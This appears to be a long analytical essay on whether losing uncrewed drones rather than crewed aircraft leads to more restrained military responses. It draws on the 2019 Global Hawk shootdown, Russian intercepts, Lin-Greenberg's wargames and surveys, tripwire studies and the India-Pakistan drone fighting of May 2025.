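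Even after two men died, Russia did not attack Turkey, a NATO member backed by American nuclear weapons. Instead it targeted Turkey's allies in Syria, where it was already bombing.

### The Global Hawk and the cancelled strike

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone was in its airspace, which the United States denied. The aircraft cost $130 million, more than most fighters, so a low price cannot explain the American restraint that followed. President Trump emphasised that "we had nobody in the drone" and said that a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

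Inkstick concludes that the shootdown did not open a wider war because the Global Hawk was a drone. Trump's account the next day also gave the expected death toll as a reason. He wrote that the military had been ready to strike three Iranian sites, but that he called off the attack after he asked how many people would die and a general answered 150. He said the attack was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

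A rival explanation is that Trump called off the strike because of the expected Iranian deaths, regardless of whether the American aircraft had a crew. The best evidence for this is that he knew from the start that nobody was aboard, yet let preparations go so far. He also reportedly approved a cyberattack on Iranian military computers and imposed new sanctions within days, so he was willing to punish Iran in ways that killed nobody.

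The two explanations are hard to separate because Trump was weighing one against the other. He thought killing 150 people was an excessive response to the loss of a drone, but he might not have thought so if an American crew had been killed. His conduct six months later fits this reading. After a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq, he ordered airstrikes on the Iranian-backed militia that Washington held responsible, killing about 25 people. Days later he had the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani killed. By then, militia supporters had also stormed the grounds of the American embassy in Baghdad, so the contractor's death was not the only provocation.

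Trump's account may also be incomplete. Military planners normally give a president casualty estimates along with the options, so it would be odd if he heard the figure only minutes before the attack. Some of his advisers opposed a strike, and he had promised voters fewer wars in the Middle East. He also said he found it hard to believe Iran had fired on purpose, much as he later said the drones over Poland could have been a mistake. Another president might have judged the same facts differently.

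Iran, too, seems to have treated the presence of a crew as important. An Iranian commander said that an American patrol aircraft with about 35 people on board had been flying near the drone, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. If that is true, Iran limited its action from the beginning, and some of the restraint was Iranian.

This shows a general difficulty with comparing such incidents. Governments send drones instead of crews where they expect trouble, so they have already accepted the risk of losing the aircraft. Attackers who want to avoid a war choose drones as targets. For both reasons, responses to drone losses would be mild even if leaders did not care whether the lost aircraft had a crew.

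The opponents also differed. Russia had nuclear weapons, which gave the United States reason to fear war with it. Iran had none, but a war with Iran could still have closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

### Harassment after March 2023

Pilots might be expected to try again if they receive medals for an intercept that downs a drone and their government faces no obvious consequences. Russian fighters did harass American drones over Syria and the Black Sea that summer, and they also harassed crewed aircraft.

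| Date | Place | Aircraft | What the Russian fighters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 July 2023 | Syria | Reapers, on three successive days | Dropped flares on parachutes in their path, used afterburners in front of them, made 18 close passes in one encounter |
| Mid-July 2023 | Syria | Crewed US surveillance aircraft, four people aboard | Flew dangerously close |
| 23 July 2023 | Syria | Reaper | Flew a few metres above it and hit its propeller with a flare |
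| August 2023 | Black Sea | Reapers, on two occasions | Approached, and the drones turned back, by Russia's account |
| April 2026 | Black Sea | Crewed British Rivet Joint surveillance aircraft | Passed within six metres of its nose and set off its emergency systems |

The damage a Russian jet's flares did to a US Reaper over Syria on 23 July looks most like a repetition of the March incident. The Reaper's crew managed to fly it home, according to Air Forces Central's *Russian unprofessional behavior over Syria* (2023). C4ISRNET's *Russian jet damaged US drone with flares over Syria, US military says* reported that a senior US Air Force commander called the Russian action an attempt to knock the drone out of the sky.

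Some evidence suggests that Russian pilots took greater risks with drones than with crewed aircraft. That spring and summer, their jets came as close as 500 feet (150 metres) to crewed American aircraft over Syria and considerably closer to drones, according to Gordon (2023), in *U.S. Drones, Russian Fighters Clash (Again) Over Syria*. A Russian defence official, Oleg Gurinov, said that Russia bore no responsibility for the safety of drone flights it had not agreed to, a position he could hardly have taken so casually about crewed flights.

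This does not show that Washington's mild response caused the harassment. The timing over Syria does not fit, since the American commander for the Middle East told the Senate on 16 March, only two days after the collision, that Russian aggression there had increased. Much of the later harassment was not aimed at drones. The 63 breaches of safety arrangements over Syria that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported for that spring included armed flights over American ground troops.

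Dangerous flying around crewed aircraft also began well before 2023. Russian jets crossed in front of an American B-52 bomber over the Black Sea in 2020, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US drone-Russian jet collision swirls in debate*. In 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British Rivet Joint there. Britain accepted the explanation of a technical fault, resumed the flights with fighter escorts and did not retaliate. Its response was mild despite the people on board, probably because none of them died. Britain responded to the close passes of April 2026, described in the UK government's *RAF aircraft dangerously intercepted by Russian jets over Black Sea*, with only a diplomatic protest.

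Whether harassment worked seems to have depended on how much Washington wanted the flights. The Americans kept flying over Syria. Russian jets disrupted a group of Reapers there for almost two hours on 7 July, but the Americans still went on to kill the Islamic State leader they were looking for.

Over the Black Sea, where the flights could help Ukraine hit Russian targets, Washington had more to fear from a clash and gave more ground. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s Defence Ministry intercepts US drone over Black Sea waters* (2023) reported that a Reaper turned away from the Russian border on 5 August as an Su-30 approached, and the Russian Defence Ministry (2023) described an almost identical encounter on 27 August. In June 2024, days after Ukraine had hit Sevastopol with American missiles, Russia's defence minister ordered proposals for a response to the drone flights. His ministry warned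 that the flights made a direct confrontation with NATO more likely (ABC News' *Russia warns it can respond to US drone flights over Black Sea*).

According to United24 Media's *US Global Hawk drone returns to Black Sea patrol* (2025), a Global Hawk patrolled the Black Sea in May 2025 for the first time in nearly a year, during which NATO had relied mainly on British and French aircraft. The drone stayed about 130 km from Crimea. Some of the drones' work had passed to crewed aircraft such as the Rivet Joint, so the reluctance to provoke Russia with drones may have put more people at risk.

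## Experiments on whether a crew on board changes the response

Real shootdowns, even two as similar as Turkey's in 2015, differ in too many ways to show how much a crew matters. An experimenter can instead describe the same shootdown to two groups, tell only one that the aircraft had a crew, and compare the responses they favour. Lin-Greenberg did this with wargames and surveys to test remote-controlled restraint, the milder reaction he expects when a state loses a drone rather than a crewed aircraft.

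### Seven teams and one missile

The games in *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2019) took place at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017. Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience, half of whom knew air defence or drone operations, and assigned them at random to seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. Note-takers recorded the discussions and interviewed the teams afterwards.

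The players read about a dispute between two invented Central Asian states. Katunia, an autocracy, was contesting a border region with Dakastan, an American ally that hosted a US air base. Katunian forces had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace with a surface-to-air missile, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a crewed aircraft, and that all four people on board had died. The briefings were otherwise identical.

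All three crewed-aircraft teams proposed a military strike, but none of the four drone teams did. One drone team moved later flights further from the border, as Washington did over the Black Sea in 2023, and wanted diplomats to condemn Katunia publicly. Another planned to go to the United Nations, threaten sanctions, escort later drones with fighters and warn that it would respond to the next attack with force. A third chose a diplomatic protest, a higher state of alert and another reconnaissance flight. The fourth chose a show of force near the disputed region.

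One team that had lost a crew planned to hit Katunian aircraft hangars, partly because few people were likely to be in them. Another chose to strike a single missile launcher with an aircraft that stayed over Dakastan. Two of the three teams sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

The three-out-of-three result is less clear-cut than it appears. According to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), the third crewed-aircraft team ruled out punitive strikes and would attack only forces that obstructed the recovery. One drone team at first agreed to destroy the missile site but then settled for the show of force.

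Seven games are too few to measure the size of an effect, but they can show whether luck is a plausible explanation. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever they had read, random assignment would put all three in the crewed-aircraft group one time in 35. If the team with the conditional plan does not count as proposing a strike, the chance that both remaining teams would land in that group is one in seven, which is much weaker evidence of an effect.

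### Anger, prevention and reputation

Lin-Greenberg proposed two reasons why the loss of a drone should provoke a weaker response than the loss of a crewed aircraft. Because the drone is cheap, planners have little need to destroy the enemy's missiles to protect the next one. And because no one dies, there is less of the anger that makes people want to punish and more willing to take risks.

The teams' discussions fit the argument about prevention well. All three crewed-aircraft teams talked about destroying some of Katunia's forces to reduce its ability to attack again, and no drone team did. One drone team concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Players on the drone teams joked about where to bury the survivors and whether to send Katunia a bill.

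The evidence for anger is weaker and comes mostly from the players' tone. An army colonel who had lost a crew said that the gloves were off, but nobody spoke of vengeance or reprisals, perhaps because military training in the laws of war discourages such language. Players on teams that had lost a crew also talked mainly about preventing future attacks, so anger may have strengthened a decision they would have reached anyway.

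Lin-Greenberg had predicted that the drone teams would care little about looking weak, but three of the four worried about it. They thought that ignoring the attack would invite another, perhaps on an aircraft with people aboard. The show of force appealed to one team because it would leave the missile launcher intact while demonstrating that the United States could destroy it.

A state that keeps shooting down a rival's drones cannot count on a restrained response indefinitely. One drone team had promised to use force after the next attack, but the game ended before anyone could test the promise. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a harsher reply, especially from a state with few drones.

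The games have other limits. Nobody played Katunia, so they show how Americans might first respond but not whether the crisis would have grown. Using invented countries let officers speak without revealing secrets, but it also removed the history and alliances that influence a real government. The players were military planners, while presidents and ministers usually decide whether to strike. The crewed aircraft also cost more than the Predator, $17 million against about $4 million, although the teams that lost it talked about the crew and never about the money.

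Real governments have often responded less forcefully than these teams. Lin-Greenberg notes that the Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of American military aircraft outside combat zones during the Cold War. Washington generally refused to acknowledge the loss of a drone, and after losing a crew it usually sent a strongly worded protest. When North Korea killed 31 Americans aboard a reconnaissance plane in 1969, the United States assembled a large force but did not attack. The games probably get the direction of the effect right but overstate how often a dead crew leads to strikes, because players with nothing real at stake can be bolder.

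People made every decision in these games, whereas machines made some of the decisions in the RAND wargame. The Predator also had a remote pilot, so the experiment varied whether a crew was on board while keeping humans in control.

### When the pilot survives

A shootdown that kills a crew differs from one that destroys a drone both in whether people were aboard and in whether anyone died. To separate the two factors, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers about a similar shootdown. Some read about a drone, and others about a crewed aircraft whose pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. They chose among five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, officers preferred a milder response to the loss of the drone than to that of the crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

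An earlier version of the survey, in Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, shows the pattern in more detail. He gave 78 officers and 1,609 members of the American public a scenario in which a U-2 spy plane or a Global Hawk drone was shot down in international airspace.

| What the respondents read | Officers choosing a show of force or a strike | Officers choosing a strike | Public choosing a show of force or a strike | Public choosing a strike |
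|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 81% | 57% | 47% | 27% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 68% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| Drone | 37% | 21% | 20% | 8% |

The officers' figures alone cannot establish that a surviving pilot makes a difference. Only 19 officers read each of the last three versions, and in the column for strikes the captured-pilot and drone versions differ by one officer, five against four. About 400 members of the public read each version, and in their answers the gap between a rescued pilot and a drone is too wide to be due to chance.

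Nobody died in either of those cases, so grief cannot explain the gap. Lin-Greenberg suggests that firing at a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, and that respondents thought the pilot survived by luck. The higher price of many crewed aircraft may also have influenced them.

The officers explained their choices in a sentence or two. Sixty-five per cent of those who read about a dead pilot mentioned the need to show resolve or protect American interests, compared with 42% in each of the groups that read about a captured pilot, a rescued pilot or a drone. As in the wargames, the officers thought that losing a drone affected the country's reputation.

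The survey can show that a death makes officers readier to strike a missile site, but not whether they would accept a war, because the most forceful option was one airstrike. Lin-Greenberg told the 78 officers that the rival was a strong regional power, which is less formidable than a nuclear-armed one. The public favoured milder responses to strong rivals than to weak ones, which suggests that fear of a nuclear power would restrain people further, whether or not the aircraft they lost had a crew.

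### Sent more often, shot at more often

Besides restraint after a loss, the thesis includes the claims that governments send drones where they would not send crews and that their rivals shoot more readily when no one is aboard. Lin-Greenberg tested both claims in the same research.

In a wargame about which reconnaissance aircraft to deploy, only one team wanted to use a crewed plane, which it paired with a drone. One of its members argued that an enemy would be more reluctant to shoot at people. Members of the public, however, were more supportive of sending troops on a mission likely to succeed than a drone on one likely to fail.

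To study the defender's side, he asked the 78 officers about an armed aircraft approaching an allied base in the Middle East. It had come close five times that week and was not answering the radio. Half of the officers read that it was a piloted, Russian-designed Su-25 jet, and half that it was an Iranian Shahed 129 drone. Of those who read about the jet, 10% would have shot it down, compared with 51% of those who read about the drone. Among 303 members of the public, the figures were 9% and 36%.

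Of the officers who read about the drone, 59% justified their choice by its hostile intent or the need to defend the base, compared with 36% of those who read about the jet, though the two aircraft behaved identically. A wargame with the same seven teams suggests how this happens. The three teams that faced a crewed jet looked for innocent explanations, such as a defector, a lost pilot or a broken radio. They planned to send fighters to escort the jet out and to give the pilot chances to leave. The four teams that faced a drone were quicker to treat it as an attack, and only one of them discussed whether shooting it down might raise tensions.

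Skipping steps makes some sense with a drone, since nobody aboard can see a warning shot. But on this evidence, defenders give drones the benefit of the doubt less often than jets, even though drones may need it more because they stray more easily.

Lin-Greenberg thinks officers shoot at drones because they assume their rivals will be as restrained as they would be. Players in his games called a drone shootdown less escalatory, but none explicitly inferred the enemy's restraint from their own. Some players also met a drone in one game and a crew in the other, so they may have guessed what he was testing.

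### The Remote Revolution

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) combines the experiments with evidence from American and Israeli drone operations. He argues that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate. One reason is that leaders who lose only a machine show restraint. Another is that drones collect intelligence, which can prevent a high-stakes clash by showing each side what the other is doing. He also argues that a drone attack offends the target's honour less than an attack by a crewed aircraft, and so provokes a less aggressive reply.

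The publisher's summary says the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than commonly argued. Lin-Greenberg is more cautious. He told MIT News that the pattern might change if leaders used drones against new kinds of target, and he acknowledges in the book that drones do not prevent war. He also warns of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when the consequences seem small. This could affect many governments, since about 100 countries now have access to military drones.

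### Risk per encounter and number of encounters

If drones make each encounter safer and encounters more common, the total danger could go either way. The example below uses invented numbers.

Let r be the probability that one encounter grows into a wider clash, and n the number of encounters in a year. If the encounters are independent, the probability that none grows into a wider clash is (1 − r)^n, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − r)^n.

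| Kind of craft (invented numbers) | Encounters a year | Risk per encounter | Risk of at least one wider clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 20 | 1% | 18% |
| Drones | 40 | 0.25% | 10% |
| Drones | 80 | 0.25% | 18% |
| Drones | 200 | 0.25% | 39% |

When the risk per encounter, r, is small, the total risk over n encounters depends almost entirely on n multiplied by r. Cutting r to a quarter therefore leaves the total almost unchanged if there are four times as many encounters. Restraint reduces the total only if it lowers r by a larger factor than the number of encounters rises.

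Defenders' greater readiness to shoot at drones makes this harder. The risk per encounter is the probability that the defender shoots down the intruder, multiplied by the probability that the shootdown leads to a wider clash. Suppose defenders shot down 10% of crewed intruders and 51% of drones, as the surveyed officers did. If one crewed shootdown in ten led to a wider clash, the risk per crewed encounter would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. For a drone encounter to carry a quarter of that risk, or 0.25%, no more than about one drone shootdown in 200 could lead to a wider clash. A drone shootdown would therefore have to be about 20 times less likely to lead to one than a crewed shootdown.

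Lin-Greenberg's games are consistent with a difference that large, but they cannot measure it. Encounters are also not independent in practice. A government that ignores one lost drone may retaliate for the fifth, or two rivals may get used to losing drones and react less to each loss. The formula also counts every wider clash as equally bad, although an exchange of fire at a border post is far less serious than the bombing of an air base.

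### Can a cheap weapon show resolve?

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that the theory of costly signals holds for armed drones. In an essay, Zegart (2014) argued that the cheap signals drones make possible might coerce opponents better than costly deployments of ground troops.

Zegart then surveyed 259 foreign officers who were studying at the US National Defense University and the Naval War College between 2015 and 2017. According to Stanford's account of the research, costly threats may be less credible than theorists assumed. Zegart argues that long, inconclusive wars test whether a country can keep fighting more than whether it will start. An opponent can hope that casualties will eventually drive ground troops home, but it has no such hope against drones. She adds that the certainty of precise punishment can change an enemy's psychology, and that drones let the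 attacker inflict heavy losses while losing very little.

Her argument is about what she calls next-generation drones, essentially fighter jets without pilots, and a confrontation in which only one side has armed drones. China, Russia and the United States all have drones and can shoot down other countries'. Part of the reasoning still applies to grey-zone flights. If China sent a drone past Yonaguni every week for three years, Tokyo could reasonably conclude that the flights would continue, but it would learn much less about whether Beijing would fight over them.

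Zegart and Lin-Greenberg draw nearly opposite lessons from the low cost of drones. Zegart concludes that it makes a threat to continue believable. Lin-Greenberg's players wrote off the Predator as "a mostly disposable asset", and a rival who knows this can shoot drones down with little fear of retaliation. The two findings are compatible, because Zegart's officers judged the credibility of threats and Lin-Greenberg's players decided what to do after a loss. But if a rival can safely destroy drones, the sender's staying power depends on how many it can afford to lose.

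### Do soldiers' deaths bring countries into war?

A tripwire force works only if its soldiers' deaths lead to war rather than just a limited reprisal. The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward have tested this idea on the American public.

Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* describes an earlier survey that measured only the effect of having troops in the country under attack. Stationing tens of thousands of Americans there raised support for intervention by about three percentage points. In *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), Musgrave and Ward described hypothetical attacks on the troops themselves and found that they increased support for escalation only modestly. Their later article, *The tripwire effect* (Musgrave and Ward, 2023), used two kinds of experiment, one in which respondents read complete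 scenarios and a conjoint experiment, which varied many features at once to estimate how much each mattered. They concluded that the effect is "at best, far weaker" than analysts and policymakers commonly assume.

Other surveys found that deaths matter more, but they measured disapproval of a leader who backs down rather than support for a war. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast 2021) describes an experiment by Michael Tomz in which a president threatens to expel an invader and then does nothing. Respondents disapproved more strongly if 20 Americans had died in the early fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar effect in Britain with the deaths of four pilots. However, disapproving of a leader who broke a promise is easier than supporting a war, and a leader can soften the disapproval by explaining the retreat well.

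Reiter and Poast also examine real cases in which American forces died. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers, killing 126 Americans. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, there was no public outrage, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the public did not demand a wider war, and the United States eventually withdrew.

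Schelling's best example, West Berlin, looks weaker now that archives have opened. They contain no sign that Stalin or Khrushchev planned to invade the city, so there may have been no attack for the garrison to deter. The two scholars also point out that a quick conquest can succeed even if deaths do create pressure to respond, because the attacker may have dug in before reinforcements arrive. They compare Korea in 1949, when they think a substantial American force deterred the North, with 1950, when a small one did not. They advise sending enough troops to change the local balance of power.

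The Korean evidence compares only two years, 1949 and 1950, and much besides the number of American troops changed between them, including Stalin's willingness to support an invasion. The argument about Berlin is also hard to settle, because an effective garrison may deter anyone from even planning an attack. The surveys and the deaths of 1941, 1983 and 1993 are better evidence that killing a few soldiers does not automatically draw a country into war.

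That conclusion is compatible with Lin-Greenberg's, because the studies made different comparisons. He compared reactions to crew deaths with reactions to the loss of uncrewed machines, and the most forceful option in his survey was a limited strike. Musgrave and Ward asked whether attacks on troops increase support for a wider intervention. Deaths can make people much more willing to bomb a missile site while hardly changing their willingness to fight a war.

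The two studies disagree about why people respond. Lin-Greenberg's officers talked mostly about deterring future attacks, and several worried that their country would look weak. Musgrave and Ward found that the public's reaction reflected a desire for revenge more than concern about reputation. Officers may have learned to justify force by its future effects, or officers and the public may think differently. If revenge is the main motive, replacing a crew with a drone should remove most of the pressure on a government to respond, but if reputation is, some of that pressure remains, as it did for three of Lin-Greenberg's four drone teams.

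Sending a crewed patrol instead of a drone may benefit a government less by committing the country to war than by making the other side hesitate to fire. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's survey were five times as likely to shoot at the drone as at the crewed jet. Most of those who chose not to shoot at the jet wanted to intercept it, which would have put their own pilots close to it, as happened over the Black Sea and off Hainan.

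## Drones in the India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025

Lin-Greenberg's players each dealt with a single incident and never learned what the enemy did next. In May 2025, India and Pakistan sent drones against each other for three nights, and each government had to decide how to answer the other's last attack. Smugglers and soldiers had flown drones across this border for years, but the two armed forces had never before used them to cause damage on both sides.

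### Four days

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-governed Kashmir. A group called the Resistance Front claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim. India regards the group as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant organisation based in Pakistan, and blamed the Pakistani state. Pakistan denied involvement and suggested that India had staged the killings. The public evidence linking Pakistan to the group was thin, according to *Four Days in May* (2025), a Stimson Center reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary. Most foreign governments still accepted India's conclusion because Pakistan had supported such groups for so long.

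India struck nine sites shortly after 1 a.m. Indian time on 7 May. Its army apparently hit the seven nearest Kashmir with guided artillery and drones. Cruise missiles and glide bombs hit the other two, in Muridke and Bahawalpur in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. India said it had killed more than 100 terrorists and avoided military targets. Pakistan said 40 civilians had died. Clary doubts the Indian figure because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had reportedly begun to empty likely targets.

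Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets that night, and Clary found evidence for up to four. Ahmad (2026), writing for a Pakistani think tank, puts the number at seven. India would not discuss its losses until 31 May, when its most senior officer, General Anil Chauhan, admitted some without giving a number. India says all its pilots survived.

Over the next two days, India and Pakistan did most of their long-range fighting with drones. The table draws on Clary's account and takes the number of places attacked from NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*.

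| When | What happened | What the two sides claimed | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistani drones over northern and western India | India: attacks on 15 places. Pakistan: no attack | Videos show Indian air defences firing, with little sign of damage |
| Morning of 8 May | Indian drones against air defences in Pakistan | India: a radar in Lahore "neutralized". Pakistan: 25 drones shot down, four soldiers hurt, "partial damage" | Videos and debris confirm the attack |
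| Night of 8–9 May | More Pakistani drones; Indian armed drones against four air-defence sites | India: attacks on 36 places, one Pakistani radar destroyed. Pakistan: no attack, 48 Indian drones shot down by midday | Fewer pictures of the Indian attack than of the previous morning's |
| Night of 9–10 May | Pakistani explosive drones and ballistic missiles; Indian missiles against 11 sites | Pakistan: major damage to 15 air bases. India: limited damage at four places | Satellite pictures show damage at most of the Pakistani bases India named, and no clear damage in India |

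The two governments agreed to a ceasefire on the afternoon of 10 May. The fighting had killed at least 70 people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Alleges Drone Violations Along Kashmir Border*. Clary counts more than 50 deaths from the firing near the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. Drones killed very few people, although they got most of the attention.

### What the drones did, and who chose their targets

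Pakistan's early drone waves seem to have been probes, meant to make India's air defences reveal their positions and use up missiles. Indian newspapers described most of the aircraft as "poor quality, basic drones" that may have been used to clutter radar screens. EurAsian Times puts the number launched on 9 May at 400 to 500 and calls the operation reconnaissance. The reconnaissance claim is an inference by a writer who thought India was firmly in control, but it fits the lack of damage.

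India used its drones mainly to destroy radars. Both sides also harassed cities, whether or not they intended to. Indian drones reached Lahore and Karachi, and Pakistan said that one had killed a civilian. India closed 32 airports to civilian flights.

| Craft | Side | Reported use | Who or what chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | India | Destroying radars | Software, which homes in on a radar signal |
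| Harop | India | Destroying radars and other air defences | An operator watching video, though it can also home in on radar signals |
| Banshee | India | Probably a decoy | It attacks nothing |
| Songar | Pakistan | Armed attack | An operator, who aims and fires |
| Yiha-III | Pakistan | Crashing into targets with a small warhead | Probably planners, before launch |

The Israeli-made Harpy is an autonomous weapon. Its crew chooses an area and a time, and the drone circles there until it detects a radar of the right kind, then dives on it without further human approval. If Indian press reports of its use are right, India attacked a nuclear-armed neighbour with an autonomous weapon on the morning of 8 May, yet public debate afterwards was almost entirely about other issues. The Harop, a newer version, lets an operator call off the attack. India has not said how it divided the missions between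 the two drones.

A Harpy can recognise a radar's signal but not what the radar protects, so it would treat a radar guarding a nuclear base like one guarding an ordinary airfield. This could be important in a worse crisis. The people who draw the search area have to know beforehand which radars guard nuclear bases. Most of the other drones left the choice of target to people, so more human control would not have prevented most of these attacks.

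### Drones as a lower rung

The drones may have been a lower rung on the escalation ladder, which gave both governments room to manoeuvre, or a step towards missile strikes. The best argument for the first view is in Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025), by the South Asia scholar Joshua White. He describes an emerging "grammar" of escalation in which artillery fire across the Line of Control is fairly routine, ballistic missiles are the most alarming, and cruise missiles rank just below them. Drones occupy a "murky middle ground". Because neither military reacted to them with extreme alarm, White suggests they could be useful in later conflicts without causing much escalation.

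India opened with cruise missiles and then switched to drones on 8 May, so its second attack was milder than its first. It described the second attack as "in the same domain, with the same intensity" as Pakistan's. The Wire places most of the conflict on the middle rungs of Herman Kahn's escalation ladder. In the BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* (2025), the Pakistani defence analyst Ejaz Haider said that a larger operation would probably combine crewed and uncrewed aircraft and would signal a significant escalation beyond the exchanges then under way.

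Neither government treated the loss of its drones as something it had to retaliate for, as the theory of remote-controlled restraint would predict. By 9 May Pakistan claimed to have shot down 77 Indian drones, and India had apparently stopped hundreds of Pakistani ones. *Drone Warfare & India-Pakistan* (2026), a Pakistani newspaper column republished by QOSHE, says that drones let both sides show resolve while causing "very limited destruction".

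The drone exchanges also took up time during the three days between India's first strikes and its attack on the air bases. Foreign governments could have used those days to mediate, but on 8 May the US vice president, J.D. Vance, called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business", and serious American pressure began only on the evening of 9 May.

### Drones as a step towards missiles

India's own explanation is the best evidence for the opposite reading. Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, said the leadership decided to "strike where it would hurt" after "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones. By his account, two nights of drone attacks led directly to India's missile strikes on 11 sites.

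The Indian drones may have helped those missiles get through. Clary thinks the earlier attacks may have damaged Pakistan's air defences and made their crews reluctant to switch on their radars. White warns that an attack on radars can look like preparation for a deeper assault. One did follow in this case, though India may not have been planning one on 8 May.

Deniability was another problem. Basrur (2025), in *The Use of Drones Marks a New Phase in India-Pakistan Hostilities*, argues that drones allow precise strikes that a government can disown, but also raise the risk of miscalculation. Pakistan denied sending any drones on the first two nights, so its public saw India's reply on 8 May as a fresh attack. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in *India's 'Israeli drone' gamble* (2025), called it "a new and dangerous phase". Some members of the Pakistani elite privately complained that their government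 should already have hit back, although India said it had. Even if Pakistan had retaliated, its denial left it under public pressure to launch a visible attack.

But Bharti's explanation is also a justification. India had made a point of sparing military targets on 7 May, and now it had to explain why it was bombing air bases. Pakistan would very likely have retaliated for the deaths on 7 May even without drones, and in 2019 it had used crewed jets. On 9 May its military spokesman said that India "should take a hit" at a time of Pakistan's choosing. Without drones, Pakistan might have delivered that hit two days earlier.

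It is unclear which side used missiles first on the last night of the fighting. Indian air defences intercepted an object near Sirsa, 130 km from the border, shortly after midnight on 10 May, and Indian reports identified it as a Pakistani ballistic missile. India's strikes on 11 sites began at about 1.40 am. An attack of that size takes longer than that to prepare, so India must have had its plan ready before the intercept.

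The drones may have delayed the use of missiles without replacing them. Their effect depended largely on what they attacked. India could ignore a cheap drone that did no harm over a garrison town, but each radar Pakistan lost made the next attack harder to stop. Indian drones aimed at air defences therefore put more pressure on Pakistan's commanders than the far more numerous Pakistani drones that accomplished nothing put on India's.

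### The captured pilot of 2019

India and Pakistan had fought a shorter air battle in February 2019, and the capture of an Indian pilot had a large effect on how it went. On 14 February a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and twelve days later its jets bombed what it called a militant camp near Balakot, inside undisputed Pakistani territory. The next day Pakistani jets bombed near Indian military sites. In the fight that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman, who had parachuted onto the Pakistani side.

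Videos of a crowd beating the pilot spread within hours, and his capture increased the pressure on India. Reuters reported the following month that India had threatened to fire at least six missiles, and that Pakistan had promised to fire more in return. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi later told an election rally that he had warned Pakistan of the consequences if it did not return the pilot.

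Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, announced on 28 February 2019 that he would release the captured Indian pilot, Abhinandan Varthaman, as a gesture of peace, and Varthaman crossed the border the next day. Khan could present the release as generous, while Modi could credit Indian pressure. The crisis died down, although firing in Kashmir continued. Three days after the release, India said that one of its fighters had shot down a Pakistani drone over Rajasthan, but the crisis did not flare up again.

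Neither side captured a pilot in 2025. Clary found no evidence that any crewed aircraft had entered the other country's airspace, so the Indian jets that were lost came down in India. That probably made it easier for India to keep silent about its losses for more than three weeks, which it could hardly have done if Pakistan had shown a captured pilot on television. Without a pilot to return, the two countries also lacked an easy way to de-escalate, because handing back a drone's wreckage would not have been a meaningful gesture. Pakistan did hold an Indian border guard who had strayed across the border in April, but it returned him only on 14 May, after the ceasefire.

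Crews stayed on their own side of the border more because of long-range missiles and fear of air defences than because drones had replaced them. The two crises also differed in the scale of India's first strike and in the weapons available, so the pilot's capture cannot fully explain why they unfolded differently. Still, his case suggests that having a person involved raises the stakes of a crisis and can also provide a way to end it. The detention of a crew on Hainan in 2001 prolonged that dispute because Beijing wanted an apology in exchange for their release. Khan released the pilot after two days, so the effect of a captive depends heavily on what the captor wants.

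### Nuclear signals and American telephone calls

Clary judges that the public nuclear signals of May 2025 were weaker than those in many earlier crises between the two countries. The clearest came at about eight in the morning on 10 May, when Pakistan's military said the prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said nobody had scheduled a meeting.

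About five hours before the announcement, India had hit Nur Khan air base, near the capital. The base shares a military cantonment with the Strategic Plans Division, which handles nuclear planning, although the division's offices are more than a kilometre away. In *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) considers this strike the biggest risk of inadvertent escalation in the four days, because Pakistan could have taken it for a threat to its ability to order a nuclear response. She interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, including former Indian officers who told her that the strike was not aimed at nuclear facilities. One of them said, however, that its closeness to a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan.

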